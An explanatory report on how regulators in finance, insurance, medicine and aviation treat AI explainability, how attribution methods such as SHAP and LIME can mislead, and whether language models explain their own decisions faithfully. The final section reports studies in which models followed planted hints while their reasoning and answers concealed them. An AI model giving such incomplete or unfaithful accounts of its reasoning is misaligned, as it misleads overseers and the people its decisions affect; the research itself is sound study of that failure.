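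In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. This finding is more persuasive because firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance to their own regulators, and the true proportion might be higher. The firms most often used feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their influence, and SHAP, a method of feature attribution. This shows that the methods are available and convenient, but not that they are accurate. Since the respondents were firms, neither survey is much evidence of what an individual loan officer needs from an explanation.

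### Insurance

The main danger to an insurer is misjudging risk and charging too little. Suppose a pricing model wrongly treats a group of dangerous drivers as safe. The insurer offers them lower premiums than its competitors do, so they sign up in large numbers, and the insurer discovers its mistake when the claims arrive. An explanation might have revealed in time that the model relied on something unrelated to accidents. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of underpricing and of unlawful discrimination against customers. The paper is advice and creates no new requirements.

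The IAIS wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations of AI systems' outcomes, particularly when a system could materially affect customers or an insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. It could also use a complex model provided it also uses a tool such as Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features, or LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around a single case.

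The IAIS accepts these tools with reservations. Insurers have to consider and document the tools' limitations, and could choose a simpler model where the tools are inadequate or the risks are high. Some systems, such as those that combine images, audio and text, may be impossible to explain adequately. For these, the IAIS suggests that insurers compensate with other measures, such as human oversight.

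Its examples of what to tell customers are less careful. One, based on SHAP, would tell a driver that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her vehicle type and 20% on her location. Suppose her clean driving record had taken £80 off her premium, while her car added £60, her address £40 and other factors £20. Ignoring the direction of each effect would give exactly those percentages. She would probably conclude that she was paying extra because of her driving, when it had saved her money. In another example, a chatbot tells a customer that it is 85% confident in its answer about her policy and offers to connect her with a person, which might be useful but does not explain the answer.

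The IAIS recognises that other audiences, such as auditors and supervisors, need more than this. They should get technical information, such as how the insurer collected its data, which features mattered and why its developers made their choices. This puts them in a much better position than the customer to notice a wrong explanation, if they have the expertise and time to check.

### Medicine

In US medicine, a good enough explanation can help exempt software from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), written for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets out the law's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It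 must work with medical information, such as symptoms and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A doctor might follow bad advice from the software, or fail to act because it did not prompt her. In its current guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers tell her who the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out relevant facts about her patient, including any missing data. The FDA expects a plain-language account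 even if the software is complex or proprietary, but warns developers not to overload the reader. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

This can work well when the software applies published medical knowledge. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in clinical guidelines, so a doctor can check the match herself. With a machine-learning model, there might be no guideline to check against. The doctor could learn that the developers trained the model on 40,000 patients and that it did well in a trial. That would help her decide how much to trust the model in general, but would not tell her why it recommended a particular drug for this patient. The FDA thinks doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the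 patient, but does not specify how a developer should establish that its account of that logic is faithful.

The FDA also assumes that doctors can't properly review a recommendation in an emergency. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. It also regulates alarms that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The law firm Covington's briefing *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

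The FDA cites only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference, to support its view that urgency makes automation bias worse. The claim is plausible, since a doctor with no time to check the advice can do little but follow or ignore it. But that doesn't show that doctors with more time will use that time well, which experiments would have to test.

The exemption also gives developers an incentive to provide explanations that make doctors feel able to judge a recommendation for themselves, whether or not the explanations help them do so. A developer that meets all four conditions avoids device regulation, so its explanation replaces scrutiny that the FDA might otherwise have given the software. The FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

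### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability as one part of a larger case for trusting an AI system. The second issue of its machine learning guidance describes it as a foundation concept alongside an assessment of ethics and "learning assurance", which concerns how engineers build and check a model. For the engineering work, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, engineers manage the data, train the model, verify its performance, and then transfer it to the aircraft's hardware and software without adversely affecting its behaviour. Independent verification follows, and then the more traditional checks on the whole system. This process tests the model and doesn't require anyone to see an explanation.

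François Triboulet, an EASA expert, told Aviation Week that explainability was also meant to maintain "the trust of all stakeholders" throughout the system's life. Trust is necessary, since a pilot who ignores a reliable warning is in danger too. But a plausible, unfaithful explanation could also maintain trust, at least until something went wrong. Aviation regulators should want people's trust to depend on how reliable the system is.

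An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether anyone is there to read it. EASA's second issue covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them. In a proposed third issue, on which it took comments until August 2026, EASA (2026) adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present, an explanation can help engineers improve the system or investigators understand an accident, but it can't help anyone on board prevent one. Safety during the flight then has to come from the system's design and testing. Even where someone is present, EASA has told the International Civil Aviation Organization that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

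EASA is now trying to turn its guidance into rules. It has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### What each sector accepts as proof

| Sector and guidance | Main risk | What the firm has to show | How it can show that an explanation is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking: SR 26-2 | Losses from faulty models | The model is conceptually sound and performs as expected | No test named; interpretability measures are optional |
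| Canadian finance: E-23 | Losses, legal trouble and damage to reputation | The model works as intended and is fit for its purpose | No test named; an independent review may assess explainability |
| Insurance: IAIS paper | Underpricing and unfair treatment | Outcomes have meaningful explanations | No test named; the insurer documents the tools' limitations |
| US clinical software: FDA guidance | Professionals relying too much on software | A professional can review the basis for advice | Usability testing in some cases |
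| European aviation: EASA guidance | Accidents | The model passes verification, with explainability as a separate element | Verification of the model does not settle this |

The FDA comes closest to naming a test with usability testing, which examines whether a doctor can use an explanation. An unfaithful explanation could still pass. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, for example, random highlights helped people even though they didn't reflect the model's reasoning. In finance, the closest equivalent is the stability check that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would attach to a waiver. It tests the model's outputs, so a bank could pass even if its explanation tool was always wrong.

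Regulators have some good reasons not to prescribe a test. No measure of faithfulness is generally accepted, and a firm that knew which one its supervisor used could choose the explanation method that scored best on it. A test suitable for a credit model might also be useless for a chatbot. But if firms choose their own evidence, supervisors need to be able to tell when it is poor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will need more training for this, since even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand. Until they have it, many will have to accept a bank's explanation without being able to check it, as refused applicants do.

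## How are explanations of a model produced, and how can they misdescribe it?

Most post-hoc explanations come from experiments on the model. Software varies the details of a case, records how the output changes, and condenses the results into a few numbers or a sentence. Sometimes this summary misdescribes the model. More often it is the correct answer to a question the reader did not have in mind, and the explanation rarely includes that question.

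### One applicant, four problems

Shanklin and colleagues invented an applicant with four problems to show how a notice can mislead. Missed payments add 3 to her risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Her score is therefore 9.5, while the reference profile, which has none of these problems, scores 0. Suppose also that the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6.

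Her four factors allow only 16 combinations, and anyone could write down the score for each. A real credit model may have hundreds of inputs, so software has to choose which combinations to try and how to summarise the results. The main methods differ in how they make these two choices.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the features and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the reference profile's. The calculation starts with the reference profile and switches its features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far each switch moves the score. Because the order can matter, it does this for every possible order and takes the average. The value for feature j is:

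φ(j) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that leaves out j, and s is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference profile's. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

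Missed payments add 3 in every order, so their value is 3. Inquiries likewise get 2.5. High credit use adds 4 if the short history is already in place and nothing otherwise. The history comes before credit use in half of the 24 orders, so credit use averages 2, and the history averages 2 for the same reason. The four values add up to 9.5, which is the whole gap.

This is why her two-reason notice names missed payments and inquiries. Yet if she corrected only her credit use, her score would fall to 5.5 and the lender would approve her. Correcting only the missed payments would leave her score at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 7, so neither correction would change the decision unless she made both.

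According to Shanklin and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors an applicant would recognise, calculates a Shapley value for each factor and reports the factors with the largest values. The bank later applied for a patent. The researchers had a sensible reason for dividing joint effects, since crediting the full 4 points to both history and credit use would count those points twice.

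Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. The widely used SHAP software therefore often estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It also usually replaces the single reference profile with a sample of real people, so v(S) becomes an average over their scores.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to a single case. The software creates random variations of the case and gets the model's score for each. It gives more weight to variations that resemble the original, fits a simple linear model to the weighted results, and reports the largest coefficients. If f is the real model, g the linear stand-in and π(z) the weight on a variation z, LIME chooses g to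 make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

For a text, the variations leave out words. For a photograph, they grey out patches of the image.

Someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall as variations become less like the original. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for the coefficients that LIME produces on tabular data, which shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that each of the four factors is either present or absent, and that a variation has weight w if it differs from the applicant in one factor, w² if it differs in two, and so on. The coefficients for missed payments and inquiries are then 3 and 2.5 whatever the value of w. The coefficients for short history and high credit use are each 4/(1 + w), because each factor adds 4 points only when the other is present, which is true of a share 1/(1 + w) of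 the weighted sample.

When w is close to 1, distant variations count almost as much as near ones, and the coefficients for history and credit use are close to 2, as with Shapley values. As w falls towards 0, only the variations nearest the applicant matter, and both coefficients rise towards 4. They overtake inquiries when w drops below 0.6 and missed payments when it drops below one third, so the two main reasons change from missed payments and inquiries to short history and high credit use. The default setting that Garreau and von Luxburg describe gives a w of about 0.85 and coefficients of about 2.2, so a lender that kept it would send the same unhelpful notice as one that used Shapley values.

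### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast the model's output would change if one feature changed very slightly. For an image, software can calculate the gradient for every pixel and display the results as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels are those that affect the verdict most. Some refinements average the gradients over many inputs. SmoothGrad uses copies of the original input, each with a little random noise added. Integrated Gradients uses points along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

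The loan applicant's factors are all yes-or-no, so a slope depends on how the model would treat values in between. If the model uses a smooth formula that multiplies short history by credit use, the slopes at the applicant's position are 3, 2.5, 4 and 4. Integrated Gradients gives 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. The last two values are halved because the other factor in the product averages one half along the path.

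If the model is a decision tree instead, its score stays flat and then jumps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, point out that the slope of a tree is zero almost everywhere. The tree and the smooth formula could give every real applicant the same score but have completely different gradients. A slope of zero correctly indicates that a tiny change would not affect the score, but someone who concluded that credit use did not matter would be wrong by 4 points.

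### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. If "smallest" means the fewest factors, this applicant has two equally good answers, since either lower credit use or a longer history would bring her down to 5.5. Only the first is much use to her, because she might pay off a card this month but can only lengthen her credit history by waiting. The designer of the search has to specify which answer should rank first.

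With a large model, the software cannot try every change, so it follows rules of thumb until it finds one that works. It might tell the applicant to correct both her missed payments and her inquiries, which would succeed with a score of 4 but is more than she needs to do. Günther and colleagues show that a guarantee that the change is the smallest would also tell her that every smaller change would fail. Without that guarantee, she knows only the outcome for one altered application.

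Changing the pass mark can change the counterfactuals, but not the Shapley values of the score. If the lender refused everyone scoring above 5, for example, correcting credit use alone would no longer be enough for approval.

| Method | Missed payments | Inquiries | Short history | High credit use | Two main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | Missed payments, inquiries |
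| LIME, very wide weighting | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | Missed payments, inquiries |
| LIME, very narrow weighting | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | Short history, credit use |
| Gradient of a smooth model | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | Short history, credit use |
| Integrated Gradients, smooth model | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | Missed payments, inquiries |
| Gradient of a decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Fall in score if she corrects this factor alone | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | Short history, credit use |

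### A wrong answer or a different question?

The table contains no mistakes. Credit use does have a Shapley value of 2, and correcting it would remove 4 points. An explanation is wrong only if it implies something false about the model, and some of these methods can do that too.

LIME's linear stand-in is an example. Under very wide weighting, the stand-in gives the applicant a score of 8.5 instead of 9.5. It also predicts that correcting her credit use would leave her at 6.5, so the lender would still refuse her, when she would actually score 5.5 and get the loan. A linear model cannot represent two factors that matter only in combination. Narrow weighting corrects this prediction but makes another wrong. The stand-in now predicts a score of 1.5 if she corrected both her history and her credit use, when the true score would still be 5.5. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no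 faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the stand-in fits the variations and showing users the result. Lenders have little excuse for not doing this, since it takes little effort.

LIME can also introduce error by chance. It generates its variations at random, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty. In the loan example, short history and credit use have the same true coefficient, so if w is between one third and 0.6, chance decides which of them takes second place on the notice. Two applicants with identical files could then get different notices, only one of which lists credit use. Taking more samples reduces the noise, but the order of two features with equal true coefficients would still be random.

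LIME can also be unstable when the applicant's data change slightly. By default it sorts each numerical feature into four ranges, and Garreau and von Luxburg found that the coefficients depend only on which ranges the applicant falls into. Two people whose debts differ by £1 could get quite different explanations if a boundary lies between the two amounts, even if the model treats both people almost identically. In the earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the same researchers advised against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

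#### Applicants who do not exist

Shapley values and LIME both require the model to score invented people, some of whom could not exist. Suppose that everyone with a short history also has high credit use, and vice versa. One model adds 4 points when both are present, and another adds 4 points for high credit use regardless of history. Every real applicant gets the same score from both models, but the Shapley values for history and credit use are 2 and 2 for the first model and 0 and 4 for the second. The values differ only because the models give different scores to invented people who have one problem without the other.

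Each set of Shapley values is exact for its own model. Still, it is odd that the reasons on a real applicant's notice depend on how the model handles impossible applicants, on whom nobody has trained or tested it. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features always move together, different models can have the same Shapley values but make different predictions for real people. LIME has a similar weakness because it varies each feature independently, ignoring any correlation between them.

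Filling in the missing features using only people who resemble the applicant could remedy this, but it would make the model that ignores history appear to use it, because someone with a short history also has high credit use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version of SHAP can give large values to completely irrelevant features. A US lender that used it could name a factor that its model never scored, which Regulation B forbids.

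#### Compared with whom?

The reasons also depend on the reference profile. Suppose the typical applicant who barely passes has a short history but none of the other problems. Compared with him, our applicant's history makes no difference, and her credit use gets the full 4 points. Her notice would now list credit use and missed payments.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Comparing an applicant with such a strong profile could put a factor on the notice that many successful applicants share.

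### How often do the methods disagree?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and agreed on the direction of each effect. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

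The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For the photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produced almost uncorrelated rankings of individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

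Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead different methods to produce different false explanations. That is plausible, but their results do not show how much of the disagreement is error, because nobody knows the true explanation of a neural network. Some of it looks like a difference between two correct answers. On the criminal records, for example, the plain gradient consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients, as it does for the loan applicant's credit use, where the two methods give 4 and 2. Correct explanations can differ even for a linear formula that anyone can read. The gradient for income is its weight in the formula, while its Shapley value is that weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. If her income is exactly average, its Shapley value is zero, however heavily the model weights it.

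In a second study, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 participants from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. More worryingly, in 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When SHAP was one of the two options, they chose it about two thirds of the time. Both studies had small samples, but it is hard to see what better rule the participants could have used without first deciding what they wanted to know.

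Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are right. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME at its default setting all give the same two reasons for the loan applicant, and all omit her credit use. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for how much they disagree. This might make models easier to explain, but if the methods ended up sharing the same mistake, disagreement between them would no longer warn of it.

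### What a feature attribution cannot reveal

Someone who sees that income raised her risk score will want to know whether earning more would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a large class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the attribution alone may be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would have got on its own. Advocates of these methods often present both properties as virtues.

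To see why completeness causes trouble, suppose two models predict risk from income alone. Both give the applicant a score of 6 and both average 4 across the reference cases, so any complete method must give income a value of 2 in each. But near the applicant's income, the risk score falls as income rises in one model and goes up in the other. The value of 2 is correct for both, so she can't learn from it whether a higher income would lower or raise her score. More generally, if a model is flexible enough, someone can keep its behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen number.

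The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and that some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The range of possible models must be wide enough to allow the bending, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than its worst rate of false alarms.

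This is a worst-case result, and a lender could reasonably object that real training does not produce models designed to defeat SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues reply by showing that, for one very simple family of curves, attributions have the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

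People use SHAP to judge the effect of small changes, although its mathematics was not meant to predict them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

The theorem doesn't rule out reliable explanations in every case. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. The best option is for the user to decide exactly what she wants to know and test it by querying the model directly, as many times as necessary. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real sensitivities detected, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.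 In the loan applicant's case, the lender only needs to score her once more, with lower credit use. The lender owns the model and can do this almost for free, but the applicant usually can't do it herself.

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out some pattern of predictions for other cases that she could not rule out from the decision alone. SHAP fails to meet even this weak requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can treat any finite list of other applicants in any way and still produce the same explanation for this one. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help. If the recipient knows that the tree is shallow, SHAP becomes informative, because a shallow tree has too few branches to treat everyone differently. A lender could therefore make its explanations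 more useful by also disclosing a limit on the model's complexity.

Their standard is strict because it covers only what the recipient can conclude with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could support merely probable conclusions. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for finding bugs. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. The researchers could check this against the training data, where 99% of the examples containing the word were in the atheism class. A loan applicant has no training data against which to check the reasons on her notice.

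### Features that cancel noise

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Suppose a lender predicts default partly from applicants' bank balances, because people who keep savings are more likely to repay. The balance also includes what is left of the last pay packet, which depends on the date of the application and has nothing to do with repayment. Someone with £500 in savings who applies the day after payday might have £1,700 in her account. A good model will use the number of days since payday to subtract the extra £1,200.

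The number of days since payday is then a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions without being related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal mathematical case. Let Y be the outcome to predict and let X₂ be noise that is independent of it. The model's inputs are X₂ and X₁, where X₁ = Y − X₂. Adding the two recovers Y perfectly, so the best model gives both features a weight of 1, although X₂ alone contains no information about Y. In a medical version, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the model needs the patient's age to detect whether a reading is unusual.

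Haufe and colleagues list popular methods that mark suppressors as important, including gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals. The methods are right in the sense that the model uses the feature and would predict less accurately without it, but this does not mean that the feature is related to the outcome. A doctor who knew that age was irrelevant to a disease might reject a good model after seeing age ranked as important. A validator who found that a hiring model gave weight to sex could not tell from the attribution whether the model was favouring men or correcting another measurement for a difference between men and women.

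Advice based on suppressors can be useless. In a counterfactual explanation, the lender might truthfully tell the applicant that, with the same £1,700 balance, she would have got the loan if her last payday had been two weeks earlier, because the model would then have estimated that more of the money was savings. But if she waits two weeks and reapplies, her balance will be lower because she will have spent much of her pay. The model will still estimate her savings at £500, and the lender will refuse her again.

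A simpler model does not solve this problem, because even the weights in a linear formula can mislead in the same way. People need to know how the features relate to one another in the data as well as what the model does with them. Haufe and colleagues recommend defining the question before designing a method to answer it. One method they describe, Pattern, compares a fitted linear model with each feature separately, and in their examples it correctly gives suppressors no importance. That would suit a scientist looking for causes of a disease, but a lender who used it to write a refusal notice would risk leaving out a factor that the model had scored and that was a principal reason for the refusal.

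## Can a language model be trusted to explain its own decision?

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask the model why it refused someone. The model will reply in clear, sensible prose, which no attribution method offers, but the reply is more output from the same model and may leave out whatever decided the case. On average, self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next, but the tests so far cannot establish that any particular explanation is faithful.

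### Why the reply is not a record

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it runs a calculation over all the text so far and picks a likely continuation. Suppose it has read a loan application and written "refuse", and a loan officer asks why. It runs the same kind of calculation over the application, the refusal and the question. It does not consult a log of what it did before. If the applicant has high credit use, the model is likely to write "high credit use", whether or not that affected the refusal.

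Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to reflect real introspection. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the decision.

A model's stated reasons can have influenced its answer only if it wrote them before answering. Reasoning written beforehand, known as chain of thought, might influence the answer because the model calculates the answer from text that includes it. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long passages of this kind before they reply. Even so, the model's processing of an application may effectively determine a refusal before it writes any reasons, and the reasons may then lead to that refusal.

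Either kind of account can be what *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls incomplete or unsound. In its example, a model chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 with excellent problem-solving skills. If the model favours the woman partly because of her sex but mentions only her skills, its explanation is incomplete. The explanation is unsound if her skills made no difference to the choice.

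### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is incomplete by adding a hint to a question. They ask the question with and without the hint, and if the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to difficult reasoning tasks. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their reasoning did not mention why. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is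 not a sign of fuller disclosure.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended little on model size.

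This looks like a large improvement on 2025, but most of it may come from differences in the test. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, whose score rose from 39% to 74.8%. Its developer may have updated it in between, but Young also used more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging them. Comparisons within Young's study are fairer and suggest some progress. The newer DeepSeek model scored 15 percentage points higher than the older one, and the newer of two Qwen models scored 12 points higher than its predecessor.

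The figures also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. In one method, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. In the other, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by word search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
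| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is biggest for the professor, presumably because the word search counts any mention of him. A model might write that the professor favours C, then argue for C on other grounds as if his opinion had played no part. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement is a matter of judgement. A lender would face the same problem if its model mentioned an applicant's address in passing and then refused her a loan because of it.

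Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a customer sees. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the models were instructed to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

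#### Medicine, hiring and loans

The results in medicine are worse. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three closed models medical questions with misleading hints, which sharply reduced their accuracy. Two of the models, including ChatGPT, almost never acknowledged the hints, while Claude did so in roughly half of cases. Yet physicians rated ChatGPT's explanations highest on most measures, and lay participants thought all three models' explanations were about equally good. Their ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to which model disclosed the hints' influence.

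*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to real lending than tests that plant hints in exam questions. It has models decide on job candidates, university applicants and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. It tests whether particular factors shift the decisions by more than chance would explain, then discards those that the model mentions in its reasoning. The remaining factors influenced the model's decisions without being disclosed, and the method found some in the hiring decisions. This design is more useful to a lender than a planted hint, because the undisclosed factor might be one that the law forbids.

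#### What a missing hint proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reasonably argue that any short account of a vast calculation must leave things out, so a hint omitted in these tests may show only that the reasoning is incomplete. For some models, more than half of the passages these tests marked as unfaithful counted as faithful on other tests. When models were given more computation to answer, they mentioned the hint more often, as much as 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without appearing in it. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider evidence for C that it would otherwise have ignored, and that evidence might then change its answer.

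This is a reason to think the model's explanation isn't fabricated, but it doesn't help the applicant much. Regulation B forbids a lender to leave out a principal reason, and an incomplete explanation may omit one.

Chance can also distort the results in the other direction. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change the output. Some of the answers that switched after a hint might have switched without it, in which case the reasoning was not incomplete for leaving the hint out. Running each question several times, with and without the hint, would help to distinguish switches caused by the hint from those due to chance.

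A model could also pass such a test by citing every factor, whether or not it affected the decision. To prevent this, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) records whether each inserted factor changed the decision and whether the explanation cited it. A faithful model should cite a factor if and only if it had an effect, so the paper measures the correlation between effect and citation across many cases. It then uses the same records as rewards in training. This is promising, though a model trained this way might learn to report the kinds of factor that researchers insert and omit others.

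Finally, hint tests become less informative as models improve, because when a model ignores the hint, there is no influence for its explanation to disclose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "vanishing signal problem". It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

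### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that an applicant owes £900 a month on an income of £2,000, that this is 45% of her income, that the limit is 40%, and that it will therefore refuse the loan. A researcher changes 45% to 35% and has the model continue from that point. If the model now approves the loan, the percentage affected its decision. If it still refuses, the written reasoning may have had no effect, or the model may have recalculated the percentage from the £900 and £2,000.

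In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it and inserting mistakes. According to Young, this dependence varied substantially from task to task. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another.

In medicine, language models' answers seem to depend little on individual reasoning steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time from answers to medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step improved the answer about as often as it harmed it.

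The 10% figure is weaker evidence against the model's explanations than it seems, because if either of two reasons is enough for a diagnosis, removing one will change nothing. The other finding is stronger evidence. If the steps had been helping the model answer, deleting them should have made the answers worse more often than better.

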